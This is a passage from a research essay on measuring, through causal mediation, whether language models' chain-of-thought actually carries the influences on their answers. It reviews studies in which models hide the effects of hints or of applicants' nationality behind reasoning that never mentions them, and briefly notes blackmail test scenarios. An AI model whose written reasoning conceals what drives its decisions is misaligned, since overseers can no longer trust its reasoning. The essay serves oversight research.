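If the sampler makes new draws for each question, the result is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76. If it reuses its draws by the Gumbel-max method, every run whose reasoning supports B without the hint also has reasoning that supports B with it, and the result is 0.70. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases. An experimenter can run either version by copying activations between runs, but the result depends on how the runs are matched, even when it is averaged over many runs. When the text is the mediator, the average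 doesn't depend on the matching.

The experimenter would also have to decide which activations constitute the thought. Marking where a text begins and ends is much easier.

### Two ways to transplant reasoning

An experimenter who moves reasoning from one question to another can let the model re-read the text after the new question, as in the transplants described so far. The mediator is then the text alone. If the experimenter carries over the cached activations as well, the mediator also includes the activations at the text's tokens. Cached keys also encode a token's position, so if the two questions differ in length, the experimenter has to correct the positions.

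Suppose the reasoning argues for A and its wording stays the same throughout. The probability of answering B then depends on whether the model had access to the hint when it computed the activations for the reasoning, and whether it has access to the hint when it answers:

| Probability of answering B | Reasoning's activations computed without the hint | Reasoning's activations computed with the hint |
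|---|---|---|
| Answering step without the hint | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Answering step with the hint | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Re-reading the reasoning with the hint added to the question changes both the activations and the answering step, so the direct effect is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, the same controlled direct effect as before. Carrying over the activations from the bare question gives a direct effect of only 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03. The remaining 0.17 comes from the hint's effect on the activations at the reasoning tokens. This part counts as direct if the mediator is only the text and as indirect if the mediator includes the activations.

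The natural effects change in the same way. Suppose that, given B-reasoning, the model answers B with probability 0.80 without the hint, 0.92 if it has the hint only when it computes the reasoning's activations, 0.82 if it has the hint only when it answers, and 0.95 with both. If the mediator includes the activations, the natural direct effect is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.028, compared with 0.19 if the mediator is the text alone. For the natural indirect effect, the experimenter takes the text and activations from question 1 and gives the answering step question 0. The model then answers B with probability 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.92 = 0.704, so the effect is 0.504, compared with 0.375 for the text alone. The total effect is still 0.54.

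For oversight, the relevant direct effect is 0.19, because a person reading the reasoning sees only the text and not the activations. The figure of 0.028, for text plus activations, does not mean that nearly all of the hint's influence is open to inspection. It measures only how much the answer depends on attending to the question directly once the model has processed its reasoning.

Neither transplant creates a recanting witness, because each uses only one text. Avin and colleagues show that every identifiable effect along selected paths is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the cause. An experimenter can block these arrows by giving the model separate copies of the question for writing the reasoning, computing the activations at the reasoning tokens, and answering. This extends the method of splitting the cause in two, which Robins and colleagues prove remains closely related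 to nested counterfactuals except where there is a recanting witness.

### Evidence from activation patching

Activation patching means replacing some of a network's activations in one run with those from another run and measuring how the output changes. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, used it to compute a score called the CoT Mediation Index. They ran each question with and without reasoning in the prompt. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the hidden states at the reasoning tokens with those at the same positions in the prompt without reasoning, and measured how far the log-probability of a given answer fell. For comparison, they did the same at an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning.

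If D is the fall from patching the reasoning and R is the average fall from patching random tokens, the index for a layer is

CMI = max(0, D − R) / (D + R)

with small adjustments to prevent noise from dominating when both falls are tiny. Falls of 0.6 and 0.2 give an index of 0.5, but so do falls of 0.006 and 0.002. If both falls are 0.6, the index is zero, although changing the reasoning's activations has a substantial effect. The index therefore measures how much more sensitive the answer is to the reasoning tokens than to other tokens, and not how much of an effect goes through them.

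Across eleven models and 20 questions from the StrategyQA dataset, the mean index ranged from 0.0000 for Qwen3-4B to 0.1230 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.0820 and the much larger phi-4 scored 0.0065. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues attribute the difference to training for reasoning, but one pair of models that differ in both size and training is weak evidence for this. The published table also gives phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B identical entries in every column, which looks like a copying error.

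On 20 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, the index for DialoGPT-large was zero on five and reached 0.868 on one. The paper also scored one true and one false answer to each of ten questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The index was zero for 17 of these 20 answers and never above 0.01. The paper interprets this as a near-total bypass of the reasoning.

The TruthfulQA result can't support that interpretation. The "with reasoning" prompts contained only the sentence "Let's think step by step" between the question and the answer, so there was no reasoning to bypass. The StrategyQA prompts contained facts and steps from the dataset, not text written by the models. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that a low index in a late layer doesn't prove bypass, since the model may have moved information from the reasoning to other tokens in an earlier layer. Their experiment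 also changes the reasoning and not the question, so it can't measure the question's direct or indirect effects.

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein patched smaller pieces of the hidden state. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ran GSM8K problems through two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, both alone and after three examples with step-by-step solutions. They copied features from the run with examples into the run without them and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

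In one setting, copying just two features in the larger model raised the log-probability of the correct answer by more than 3.2, which makes that answer about 25 times as probable if the logarithms are natural. In the smaller model, copying features gave no reliable benefit and often lowered the probability. The features were chosen for how much they differed between the two runs, yet in the larger model randomly chosen features often worked better. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread across many features. Much of the gain may also have little to do with the particular problem. Copying features from a different problem would test this.

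The patches affected only layer 2 and only the final token of the prompt. The model had not yet written any reasoning at that point, so the experiment shows how worked examples affect the activations that precede an answer, but not whether the model uses its own chain-of-thought.

### Models that reason in vectors

In an ordinary language model, activations carry information only from lower layers to higher ones. To use the result of a high layer to start another pass through the network, the model has to turn it into a token. This limits how much step-by-step work it can do without writing anything, although a hint can still affect the answer through the activations without going through the written reasoning.

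Latent reasoning models remove this limit by feeding a vector back into the network instead of a token. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, describe the process as

hₜ = F(x, e₁, …, eₜ)

eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

where F is the network, hₜ is the hidden state at the last position, called a latent thought, and g (a different function from the g in the causal graph) turns it into the next input. After a set number of these steps, the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens. There is no written reasoning to act as a mediator. The latent thoughts can be one, but no sampler intervenes, so each question has exactly one sequence of thoughts, and logged runs are as little help as they are under greedy decoding.

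Aswal and colleagues trained small models based on GPT-2 with two published methods, Coconut and CODI, and then removed the latent thoughts. On a task that requires following links in a graph, accuracy fell only from 98.0 to 97.8 percent for Coconut and stayed at 80.0 percent for CODI. On arithmetic, it fell from 35.7 to 7.7 percent for Coconut and from 41.8 to 25.6 percent for CODI. But removing the thoughts from a version of Coconut with a disrupted training schedule raised accuracy from 30.8 to 39.1 percent, so those thoughts were apparently making the answers worse.

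They also ran each model on a question with a different answer, inserted activations from the original question, and measured how far this restored the output for the original question. This comparison has the same form as a natural indirect effect. On the graph task, inserting the latent thoughts restored essentially nothing, while inserting the activations at the question's tokens restored a lot. On arithmetic, inserting all the latent thoughts together restored the output better than any other insertion did, in both Coconut and CODI.

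An overseer can't read latent thoughts directly, even when they carry a large indirect effect. Researchers have tried to decode the thoughts into words and found intermediate results of calculations in CODI. Aswal and colleagues found such results even more often in a control model that used learned, fixed placeholder tokens instead of feeding thoughts back into the network. Decoding an intermediate result from a latent thought is therefore poor evidence that the model reached its answer by that calculation.

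## Whether inserted reasoning is used as the model's own would be

The consistency assumption requires a model to use inserted reasoning as it would use the same text if it had generated that text itself. If it doesn't, inserted reasoning can't show how the model ordinarily behaves.

When the reasoning follows the question that produced it, consistency is almost trivial, because identical tokens give identical answer probabilities. McGrath and colleagues apply the same rule inside a network, where setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. Consistency can fail only through a careless procedure, for example if the model wrote a word as two tokens and the software encodes it as one when the experimenter pastes it back.

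Consistency applies only to text that the model would have written for that question. For other text, Y(x, c) is still defined and measurable, but there are no ordinary runs to compare it with. The network may process text differently when it conflicts with the question or contradicts itself. The measured effect is then real but may be a poor guide to what happens without intervention.

### Inserted mistakes and the language of Paris

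Most of the evidence comes from experiments that edit the reasoning and leave the question unchanged. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced a test that others have often copied. They took reasoning that a 175-billion-parameter model had written for multiple-choice questions, had a second model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, and deleted everything after that sentence. The first model then continued the reasoning and chose an answer.

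One question says that 30 percent of a population own a television and that 24 percent of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2 percent. When the 24 was changed to 20, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not an option. It chose 4.67 percent, although 7.2 percent was slightly closer.

When a mistake was inserted into the model's reasoning, roughly 52 percent of answers changed on algebra problems, but only 7 percent on easy school science questions, averaged over the places where the mistake could go. Lanham and colleagues treat an unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which the model writes when its answer is already settled.

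A thought experiment shows why an unchanged answer is hard to interpret. Someone asks you what language most Parisians speak. Before you can reply, a machine takes over your voice and makes you explain that Paris is in France and that the French all speak Italian. It then lets you give the final answer yourself. You know that the answer is "French", but the explanation you were made to give implies "Italian". An honest person would probably say "French", and the test would count that person's reasoning as unfaithful.

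A model that overrides an inserted mistake may therefore still rely on its reasoning when the reasoning is sound. It would also be odd to want a model to repeat a falsehood for the sake of consistency. However, the example doesn't show that a model uses its reasoning in ordinary runs. You would know the answer without any reasoning, and your reply correctly shows that the question alone is enough to produce the answer. The example also depends on the question being easy. If the machine had made you make a mistake in a long multiplication, you might not have had a better answer.

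The speaker in the example also knows that the words came from a machine, while a model may not know that inserted reasoning came from elsewhere. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), Napa, Singh and colleagues told four reasoning models that someone might have altered their reasoning, altered it in half of the cases, and asked the models whether it had been altered. Accuracy was usually only a little above the 50 percent expected from guessing. On two of the three sets of questions, most results were not significantly better than chance even when half the reasoning was missing. The models did no better with their own reasoning than with another model's, and without the warning they performed at chance.

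The exception was a step with no bearing on the problem, which the models found in 42.5 to 89.5 percent of cases on one set of questions when Napa and colleagues told them that one had been inserted. For a deleted or paraphrased step, the figure was in the low single digits.

### Additions with one number changed

A model doesn't have to be able to report an edit for the edit to affect how it computes the next token. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, a study from Brown University, looked for such an effect in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weights reasoning model from OpenAI. The task was to add two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the model splits the second number into hundreds, tens and units, and then writes:

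111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

It then states the sum twice more before answering. The researchers put 256 additions into one fixed template based on the model's usual wording, so even the unedited text was not exactly what the model would have written.

In their first experiment, they changed one number and checked whether the next result changed to match. For instance, if the second 511 becomes 611, a model using the number should write 641 instead of 541. On average across five steps, the model followed the edit 39.3 percent of the time. At the step where it only had to copy the finished sum, it followed the edit about half the time and otherwise wrote the original sum.

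Kang and colleagues infer that at least half the time the model had already determined its answer independently of the reasoning. This seems too strong, because the model could still get the right sum from the reasoning itself. The edited reasoning gives a wrong sum for 541 + 5 but still contains both numbers.

Their appendix suggests that much depends on whether the edit creates a contradiction:

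| Edit | Model follows the edit |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |
| Last statement of the sum only | 0% |
| Last two statements of the sum | 99.2% |

The first three rows concern the next intermediate result, and the last two concern the answer given to the user. When the model copies an intermediate sum, the two copies normally agree, so changing only one produces text that the model would hardly ever write. When both copies had the same wrong value, the model used it, even though the question still contained the original numbers. When the copies disagreed, the model mostly relied on something earlier, which Kang and colleagues take to be the two numbers in the question.

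In the second experiment the model could go on writing after the edit. Two annotators sorted 60 continuations into four groups:

- In 73.3 percent, the model explicitly corrected the error, usually starting with a word such as "wait".
- In 3.3 percent, it carried the error through to a wrong answer.
- In 10 percent, it added a step that cancelled the error, such as turning 252 + 175 into 252 + 500 − 325.
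- In 13.3 percent, it carried the error through its sums and then simply stated the correct total.

The 60 continuations came from only five additions, each edited at twelve places, so the percentages are rough. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072 continuations, it put 66.6 percent in the first group and 11.7 percent in the second.

Kang and colleagues regard the last two groups as justifications of an answer the model already had. The first group is ambiguous, because the model may have checked the sum in front of it or may have found that the sum didn't lead to an answer it had already computed. Kang and colleagues also use these groups to criticise the test that Lanham and colleagues introduced. Correcting an error and following it through both suggest that the model is using its reasoning, but only following it through changes the answer.

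### Whether the edit changes the mechanism

Kang and colleagues ran two further experiments on the network's internals at the step where changing the second 511 had worked only 21.1 percent of the time. In one, they ran the model on another addition for which the changed number was correct, then copied that number's activations into the original run, one layer at a time. The model mostly followed the changed number when they copied at any layer from 5 to 19, and mostly gave the original result when they copied at earlier or later layers.

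Late copies presumably fail because the rest of the network has already read the number. Kang and colleagues suggest that early copies fail because the early layers compare the number with its context and leave some trace of a mismatch in its activations. A copy taken from layer 5 or above carries no such trace, because there was no mismatch in the other addition.

The other experiment froze the attention pattern, the weights that determine how much each token draws on every earlier one. The researchers recorded patterns from 20 separate, unedited additions and imposed them on the 256 edited ones. The model now followed the edit 73.3 percent of the time (the match with the earlier 73.3 percent is a coincidence). Imposing a pattern from a different problem might have caused the change simply by disrupting the model, so they also tried patterns from edited versions of the same 20 additions.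 With those, the model followed the edit only 14.7 percent of the time.

They conclude that the edit changes the mechanism it is supposed to measure. In ordinary runs, the model may use the second 511 to compute the next sum, but stop relying on it when an edit makes it conflict with the rest of the text. An unedited run can't show this, because every source the model might use leads to the same result.

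The evidence is good for this one step but weaker elsewhere. At the step that copies the finished sum, both kinds of frozen pattern made the model follow the edit less often than when its attention was free, which suggests that freezing can itself do damage. A smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed the edits far more often. Kang and colleagues also haven't found out how the network registers a mismatch. Subtracting a direction associated with doubt from the activations raised the rate of following edits from 21.1 to 56.6 percent, but the average difference between edited and unedited activations was almost unrelated to that direction.

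The phrase "changes the mechanism" could also mislead, because the weights stay the same, and so does the function g that turns question and reasoning into an answer. This function gives a number more influence when the surrounding text agrees with it, which is an interaction between parts of the text. Consistency still holds, and the effect of each edit is still well defined. But the experiment undermines the inference that if a number didn't affect the answer after we changed it, it didn't affect the answer before.

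### Self-repair inside networks

McGrath and colleagues had found a similar problem when they altered parts of a network instead of editing text. They replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with its output for a different prompt. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the original answer, which they call the Hydra effect. Other late layers that normally lower the most likely token's score also lowered it less. When the altered layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

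Their toy model shows how this can deceive an experimenter. An input u sets a component x to the same value, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u)

where f is 0 if x equals u, and u otherwise. If u is 5, then x is 5 and y is 5, and all of y comes from x. If the experimenter sets x to 0, the backup f supplies the missing 5 and the output doesn't change. Removing x has no effect, although x did all the work in the ordinary run.

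Written reasoning has backups too, because its steps can repeat information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compares four ways of disturbing a single reasoning step, including deleting and paraphrasing it. The outcomes were highly correlated, which the paper attributes to models recovering the answer from other steps. An experimenter who disturbs one step at a time could therefore find that no single step matters, even if the model would fail without all of the reasoning.

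These examples all make the reasoning look less important than it is, but the opposite error is also possible. Kang and colleagues cite work by Makelov and others in which changing an internal representation activated a pathway that the network did not normally use. An inserted sentence could likewise affect the answer in a way that the model's own reasoning never does.

### Recovery, doubt and style

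Longer reasoning gives a model more chance to recover from inserted text. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weights models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. They interrupted each model's reasoning at five points with seven kinds of edit, ranging from a correct step by another model to a false fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued eight times from each edit. In most cases, the model still reached the right answer in more than half of its continuations on nearly all problems, though the smallest model did worse.

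The answers do not show how much the reasoning changed. In undisturbed reasoning, 15.3 percent of sentences expressed doubt about what came before. This share rose sharply after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. Even a correct step could prompt a check. After another model correctly wrote a three-digit number as 500 plus a two-digit one, the model wrote "wait", tried an example and decided the step was right. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the reasoning by more than 50 percent on average in every model.

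Paraphrasing all the reasoning so far had the opposite effect. The paraphrase removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same assured style, expressing doubt in only 7.6 percent of the sentences that followed. Paraphrasing also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit, although von Recum and colleagues had checked that it preserved the meaning. So inserted text can change how a model reasons even if the text contains no errors.

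A model doesn't necessarily use inserted reasoning as it would its own, even if it wrote that reasoning in a different run. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone, and inserted sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. These sentences had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail, whether they came from people, other models, or the same model in a different run.

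The researchers then sampled the model repeatedly at the point of insertion and picked sentences with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Macar and colleagues call this an on-policy intervention, meaning that the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point. Part of the difference may come from content, since a sentence written for its context can address the details of the situation.

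### Why natural effects suffer less

Measuring the natural direct and indirect effects never requires inventing a mistake, because the model itself wrote all of the transplanted reasoning for a similar question. The reasoning is in the model's usual style, and its steps are as consistent with one another as the model's steps usually are. If an intermediate sum appears twice, both copies have the same value, and gpt-oss-20b followed the edited number every time when the copies matched.

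The effects also average over many pieces of reasoning, weighted by how often the model writes each one, so no single strange text dominates. The total effect involves no inserted reasoning.

The two mixed averages, 0.39 and 0.575 in the worked example, can still be skewed when the reasoning doesn't fit its new question. Models often begin their reasoning by restating the question, so if the two questions name different gods or contain different numbers, the first line of the transplanted reasoning may contradict the question above it. The model may then rely less on the reasoning and more on the question, which lowers the indirect effect and raises the direct one.

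With hints, the mismatch is usually worse in one direction, as it was for positivity: reasoning for the hinted question may refer to a professor whom the bare question never mentions. (When the reasoning does not mention the hint, Macar and colleagues found that a model without the hint doesn't immediately backtrack from it.)

Suppose that, in the worked example, 50 of the 70 percent of runs that argue for B under question 1 mention the professor. After the bare question, reasoning of this kind leads to answer B with probability 0.60 instead of 0.80. The average for question 0 with the reasoning for question 1 is then

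0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.475

and the natural indirect effect is 0.275 instead of 0.375. By definition, 0.275 is the correct natural indirect effect for this model. It would be wrong, though, to conclude that the reasoning contributes only that much when the hint is present, since the professor is then no surprise. The two natural effects now fall 0.075 short of the total, where before they exceeded it by 0.025, and an analyst might take this for an interaction between the hint and the argument for B.

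The pure direct effect of 0.19 and the total indirect effect of 0.35 don't change, because neither requires placing hinted reasoning after the bare question. If hinted reasoning often mentions its hint, these two effects are the safer pair to report. They stop being safe if the hint asks the model to respond to it, for example by saying whether it agrees with the professor, because reasoning that ignores the request would look strange.

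A transplant normally ends where the reasoning ends, so the model cannot write "wait" and correct itself before it answers. This keeps the mediator fixed, but a mismatch may then leave no visible trace. Kang and colleagues found changes in attention that took place before the model had written another word.

Putting reasoning back after its own question can't reveal the problem either, because the text fits there. A better control is to transplant reasoning between two paraphrases of the same question. If the answers shift, reasoning from elsewhere has an effect even when the question's meaning is unchanged. To find mismatches in meaning, the experimenter can compute the probability of each transplanted token under the old and new questions and look for places where it drops sharply under the new one. It should drop, for example, where the reasoning mentions a professor who isn't in the new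 question.

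## Which part of the reasoning counts as the mediator

An experimenter has to decide where the reasoning ends before transplanting it. Models often end their reasoning with a sentence that names an option, then give the same option as the answer. Counting that sentence as part of the mediator can reclassify a direct effect as indirect, much as counting the activations did.

### The closing sentence

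Suppose a model writes some working and then a closing sentence that names A or B. The working is the same whether or not the question contains a hint at B, but the hint raises the probability that the closing sentence names B from 0.1 to 0.6. Under both questions, the answer matches the closing sentence 99 percent of the time. The probability of answering B is then:

- without the hint: 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108
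- with the hint: 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598

The total effect is 0.49. If the mediator is the whole text, a transplant carries over the closing sentence along with the working, and the model copies that sentence whichever question it sees, so the natural direct effect is 0 and the natural indirect effect is 0.49. If the mediator is the working alone, the transplant changes nothing because the working is the same for both questions. The model then writes a new closing sentence while seeing the hint, so the natural direct effect is 0.49 and the natural indirect effect is 0.

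Each split is correct for the mediator it uses. But it would be wrong to conclude from the first split that the hint works through the model's argument, since the hint didn't change a word of the argument.

The direct effect is small when the model copies its answer from the closing sentence of its reasoning. If the answer matches that sentence at least 99 percent of the time under either question, the probability of B is at least 0.99 after a sentence that names B and at most 0.01 after one that names A. Changing the question while holding the reasoning fixed can therefore move that probability by no more than 0.01. The direct effect would be just as small if the model had settled on B as soon as it read the hint.

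An experimenter who wants to know whether the argument produced the answer should therefore end the mediator before the conclusion. This can be hard, because models may state a conclusion more than once, as gpt-oss-20b did with its sums. The model must also be allowed to finish its reasoning after the cut, because forcing it to answer immediately would measure a different system, one that answers without writing a closing sentence.

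Resampling can show whether a closing sentence affects the answer or only states it. In a study of résumé screening, Macar and colleagues measured a sentence's effect by letting the model continue from just before it and from just after it, then comparing the answers. The model rejected the candidate 99 percent of the time when its reasoning included "Therefore, the answer is no", but the sentence's effect was minuscule because the earlier text had already determined the answer. In the example above, by contrast, the probability of answering B under the hint rises from 0.598 to 0.99 once the closing sentence names B.

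### Loan decisions with the nationality changed

In 2025, researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, to recommend whether to approve loans. Each application listed the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The training rewarded the model for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, and after about 150 steps it did so for about 99.5 percent of 2,000 new applications.

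The model never gave an applicant's nationality as a reason, but its reasoning changed when the nationality did. One applicant was a 65-year-old administrator whose expenses exceeded his income by about $1,000 a year. The model wrote that the deficit was no major concern when the application listed him as Canadian, but that the risk of default was relatively high when it listed him as American.

To estimate the direct effect, the researchers took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality. They switched the nationality in the application, kept the reasoning, and had the model recommend again at temperature zero. About 85 percent of the recommendations stayed the same. The model followed the rule so closely that nearly all the recommendations would have changed if it had also written new reasoning. The researchers concluded that nationality acted mostly through the reasoning.

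Readers of the experiment objected that the reasoning usually ended with a verdict, such as that the applicant was likely to repay the loan on time. A model that has written this is very unlikely to reject the loan, so one reader thought 85 percent was surprisingly low. Another reader had tried similar toy examples, found no direct effect when the whole reasoning was fixed, and suggested using a smaller part of the text as the mediator.

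The researchers' follow-up runs come close to doing that. In one, they removed the marker that ends the reasoning, so that the model could add to it. In another, they deleted the second half of the reasoning, leaving about 150 tokens, and let the model write the rest. They must have switched the nationality in these runs too, because otherwise a model that follows the rule 99.5 percent of the time would rarely have changed its recommendations.

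| Reasoning held fixed | Recommendations unchanged | Recommendations changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, with no additions | 85% | 15% |
| All of it, with additions allowed | 75% | 25% |
| First half only | 37% | 63% |

Because the original recommendations nearly always followed the rule, almost every change moves towards the rule for the new nationality, so the last column roughly measures the direct effect. For the same model, it rises from 0.15 to 0.63 when the mediator no longer includes the second half of the text.

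The 37 percent is better evidence of mediation than the 85 percent, because only about 1 percent of recommendations would have stayed the same if the model had rewritten all its reasoning. So the first half of the text, which comes before the final verdict, had a considerable influence. But it may contain smaller verdicts, such as the remark that a deficit is no major concern.

Another reader argued that the model may decide as soon as it reads the nationality and use the text only as a convenient place to store the decision. The reader predicted that longer training or noisier reasoning would then teach the model to rely on the nationality directly, and the mediation would fade. The reader proposed causing this by swapping reasoning between applications during training, so that the text becomes an unreliable guide. The prediction may well be right, but it is about a differently trained model.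 In the original model, changing the stored text would still change the decision.

### Hinted reasoning cut after every sentence

Macar and colleagues moved the boundary through the reasoning one sentence at a time. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, an open-weights reasoning model, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They asked each question with and without a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. The model answered each version 100 times, and they kept 40 problems on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points.

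For each problem, they hand-picked one piece of reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They placed its first sentence after the question, with the hint removed, and let the model continue 100 times. They then did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the hinted reasoning was included, usually without a sharp jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues published this result as a graph. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a reanalysis on a personal website, reports that the rate for 28 of the problems rose from 0.303 with none of the hinted reasoning to 0.993 with all of it. The reanalysis also found that the 47 problems in the underlying data contained only 38 different questions.

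Macar and colleagues describe the hint's influence as subtle, diffuse and cumulative, and call the result "nudged reasoning". At each step the model chooses which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and the hint slightly biases many of these choices. The word "wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30 percent less often when the question contained a hint. Macar and colleagues prefer this account to one in which the model settles on an answer and then invents a justification, and note that hints usually don't change the answer.

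The curve is weaker support for this account than it looks. We would expect its endpoint of 0.993 from the closing-sentence problem, since the reasoning has reached its conclusion by then. The curve also rises partly because it includes only reasoning that led to the hinted answer. Suppose a model gives answer B in 30 percent of its runs on a question with no hint. If we select only those runs, cut them after each sentence and resample, the rate of B must still climb from about 0.30 to nearly 1.

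The reanalysis transplanted the 14B model's reasoning into a 1.5B model from the same family. Hinted reasoning raised the rate of the hinted answer from 0.296 to 0.925. Unhinted reasoning that led to the correct answer raised the rate of the correct answer from 0.334 to 0.907. The smaller model followed both about equally, so a steep rise can also occur with reasoning that no hint has biased.

However, the individual curves for these problems don't stay flat until the end and then jump, as they would if the closing sentence alone determined the answer. Many sentences evidently contributed, though we can't tell from the curves how much the hint changed each of them. Measuring that would require cutting and transplanting all the hinted runs, including those that ended in other answers.

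The transplants between models also suggest that much of the influence comes from the text's content rather than a code specific to the model that wrote it. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with different training, gave the hinted answer 77.1 percent of the time after the full hinted reasoning, up from 30.6 percent. It resisted the hinted reasoning mostly on questions where it already leaned towards the correct answer. On some other questions, it leaned towards the hinted answer and resisted the correct reasoning.

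Zaman and Srivastava treated the whole reasoning text as the mediator when they measured the effect of a professor's hint. They too found that reasoning can carry some of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint.

### Several mediators in sequence

Instead of choosing one boundary, an analyst can treat each part of the reasoning as a mediator. The effect of the question along a chosen set of routes is called a path-specific effect. With working followed by a closing sentence, there are four routes from the question to the answer:

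- straight to the answer
- through the working only
- through the closing sentence only
- through the working and then the closing sentence

Each additional part doubles the number of routes, because every existing route can include it or skip it. Reasoning with K parts therefore has 2ᴷ routes, which is more than a billion for 30 sentences.

Most of these routes can't be measured separately. *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways* (Kundu, Chen and Song, 2026) studies mediators that occur in sequence, such as birth weight and then adolescent blood lipids as links between prenatal lead exposure and later body mass. It shows that with two mediators, the two routes through the first can't be told apart under the usual assumptions.

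To separate those two routes in a language model, the experimenter would have to make the model answer from working written without the hint, followed by a closing sentence written after working produced with the hint. The working would be a recanting witness, so the average result would depend on how the experimenter matched runs with the hint to runs without it. The combined text might also be incoherent, because the closing sentence could sum up an argument that isn't in the text.

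An experimenter can measure the combined effect of all routes that go straight from the question to a given part, whatever they pass through afterwards. For K parts, this gives K effects plus the direct effect, and together they add up to the total effect. These effects are easy to produce with a language model because the experimenter can change the question between one part and the next. Thirty sentences then require 32 averages rather than a billion.

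As an example, let the hint affect both parts. The working favours B with probability 0.2 without the hint and 0.7 with it, and the answer always copies the closing sentence. The closing sentence names B with these probabilities:

| | Working favours A | Working favours B |
|---|---|---|
| Closing sentence written without the hint | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Closing sentence written with the hint | 0.3 | 0.9 |

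The probability that the model answers B is 0.24 without the hint and 0.72 with it. If the hint is present only while the model writes the working, the probability is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59. If the hint is present only while the model writes the closing sentence, the probability is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42.

The total effect of 0.48 can be split in two ways. Adding the hint at the closing sentence first and then at the working, the order Kundu and colleagues use, gives 0.18 for the closing sentence and 0.30 for the working. Adding it at the working first gives 0.35 for the working and 0.13 for the closing sentence. The difference comes from an interaction, as it did with pure and total effects, and more parts allow more orders. A report of path-specific effects needs to state both the order and the boundaries.

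Prefix transplants fit this scheme. If the experimenter used a representative sample of hinted runs, each point on the curve would be the average answer when the model saw the hint only up to that sentence. The rise from one point to the next would be the effect of letting the hint influence one more sentence, and the rises would add up to the natural indirect effect.

Macar and colleagues also analyzed several mediators at once, using logged runs of Qwen3-8B on eight résumés. They changed only the applicant's name, from one that suggested a White man to one that suggested a Black woman. Each of the 16 mediators indicated whether a certain type of sentence appeared. Together, they accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the name's effect on the decision, and the mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. The regression ignored the order of the sentences, so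 it can't separate one causal path from another. If any of the 16 types consisted of sentences that state the decision, the closing-sentence problem would also inflate the 77.5 percent.

### Scores between pairs of sentences

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid counting routes altogether. Their method, AttriCoT, which they presented at a workshop of the ICML machine learning conference, scores how much each part of a text depends on each earlier part. It works on one finished text at a time:

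1. Divide the question, the reasoning and the answer into units, such as sentences.
2. Remove one unit and run the network over the remaining text, without generating anything new.
3. Record the average log-probability per token of every later unit.
4. Repeat for each unit, and fit a linear model that predicts each unit's log-probability from which earlier units are present.

The model for unit t is

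Sₜ = Σ αₛₜ · I(question unit s is present) + Σ βᵣₜ · I(output unit r is present) + γₜ

where Sₜ is the log-probability, I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the second sum runs over output units before t, and γₜ is a constant. The coefficients α and β are the importance scores. Since each pass covers all later units, 10 question units and 30 output units need only 40 passes beyond the original one, and these yield 735 scores.

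In the default version, if the fit includes no penalty for large coefficients, each score is the drop in log-probability from removing one unit. The linear model becomes useful when the experimenter also removes units in pairs. Wei and colleagues tried this with twice the compute and found a small improvement.

AttriCoT can locate a hint's influence without anyone having to decide where the reasoning ends. In the first closing-sentence example, suppose the hint is treated as a separate unit and the run's closing sentence names B. Removing the hint lowers the probability of B in that sentence from 0.6 to 0.1, a fall of 1.79 in natural log probability. It doesn't change the probability of the answer, because the model can still copy the closing sentence. The hint therefore gets a positive score for the closing sentence and a score of zero for the answer. If the closing sentence had ten tokens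 and only the option letter's probability depended on the hint, averaging over tokens would shrink the closing sentence's score to 0.18.

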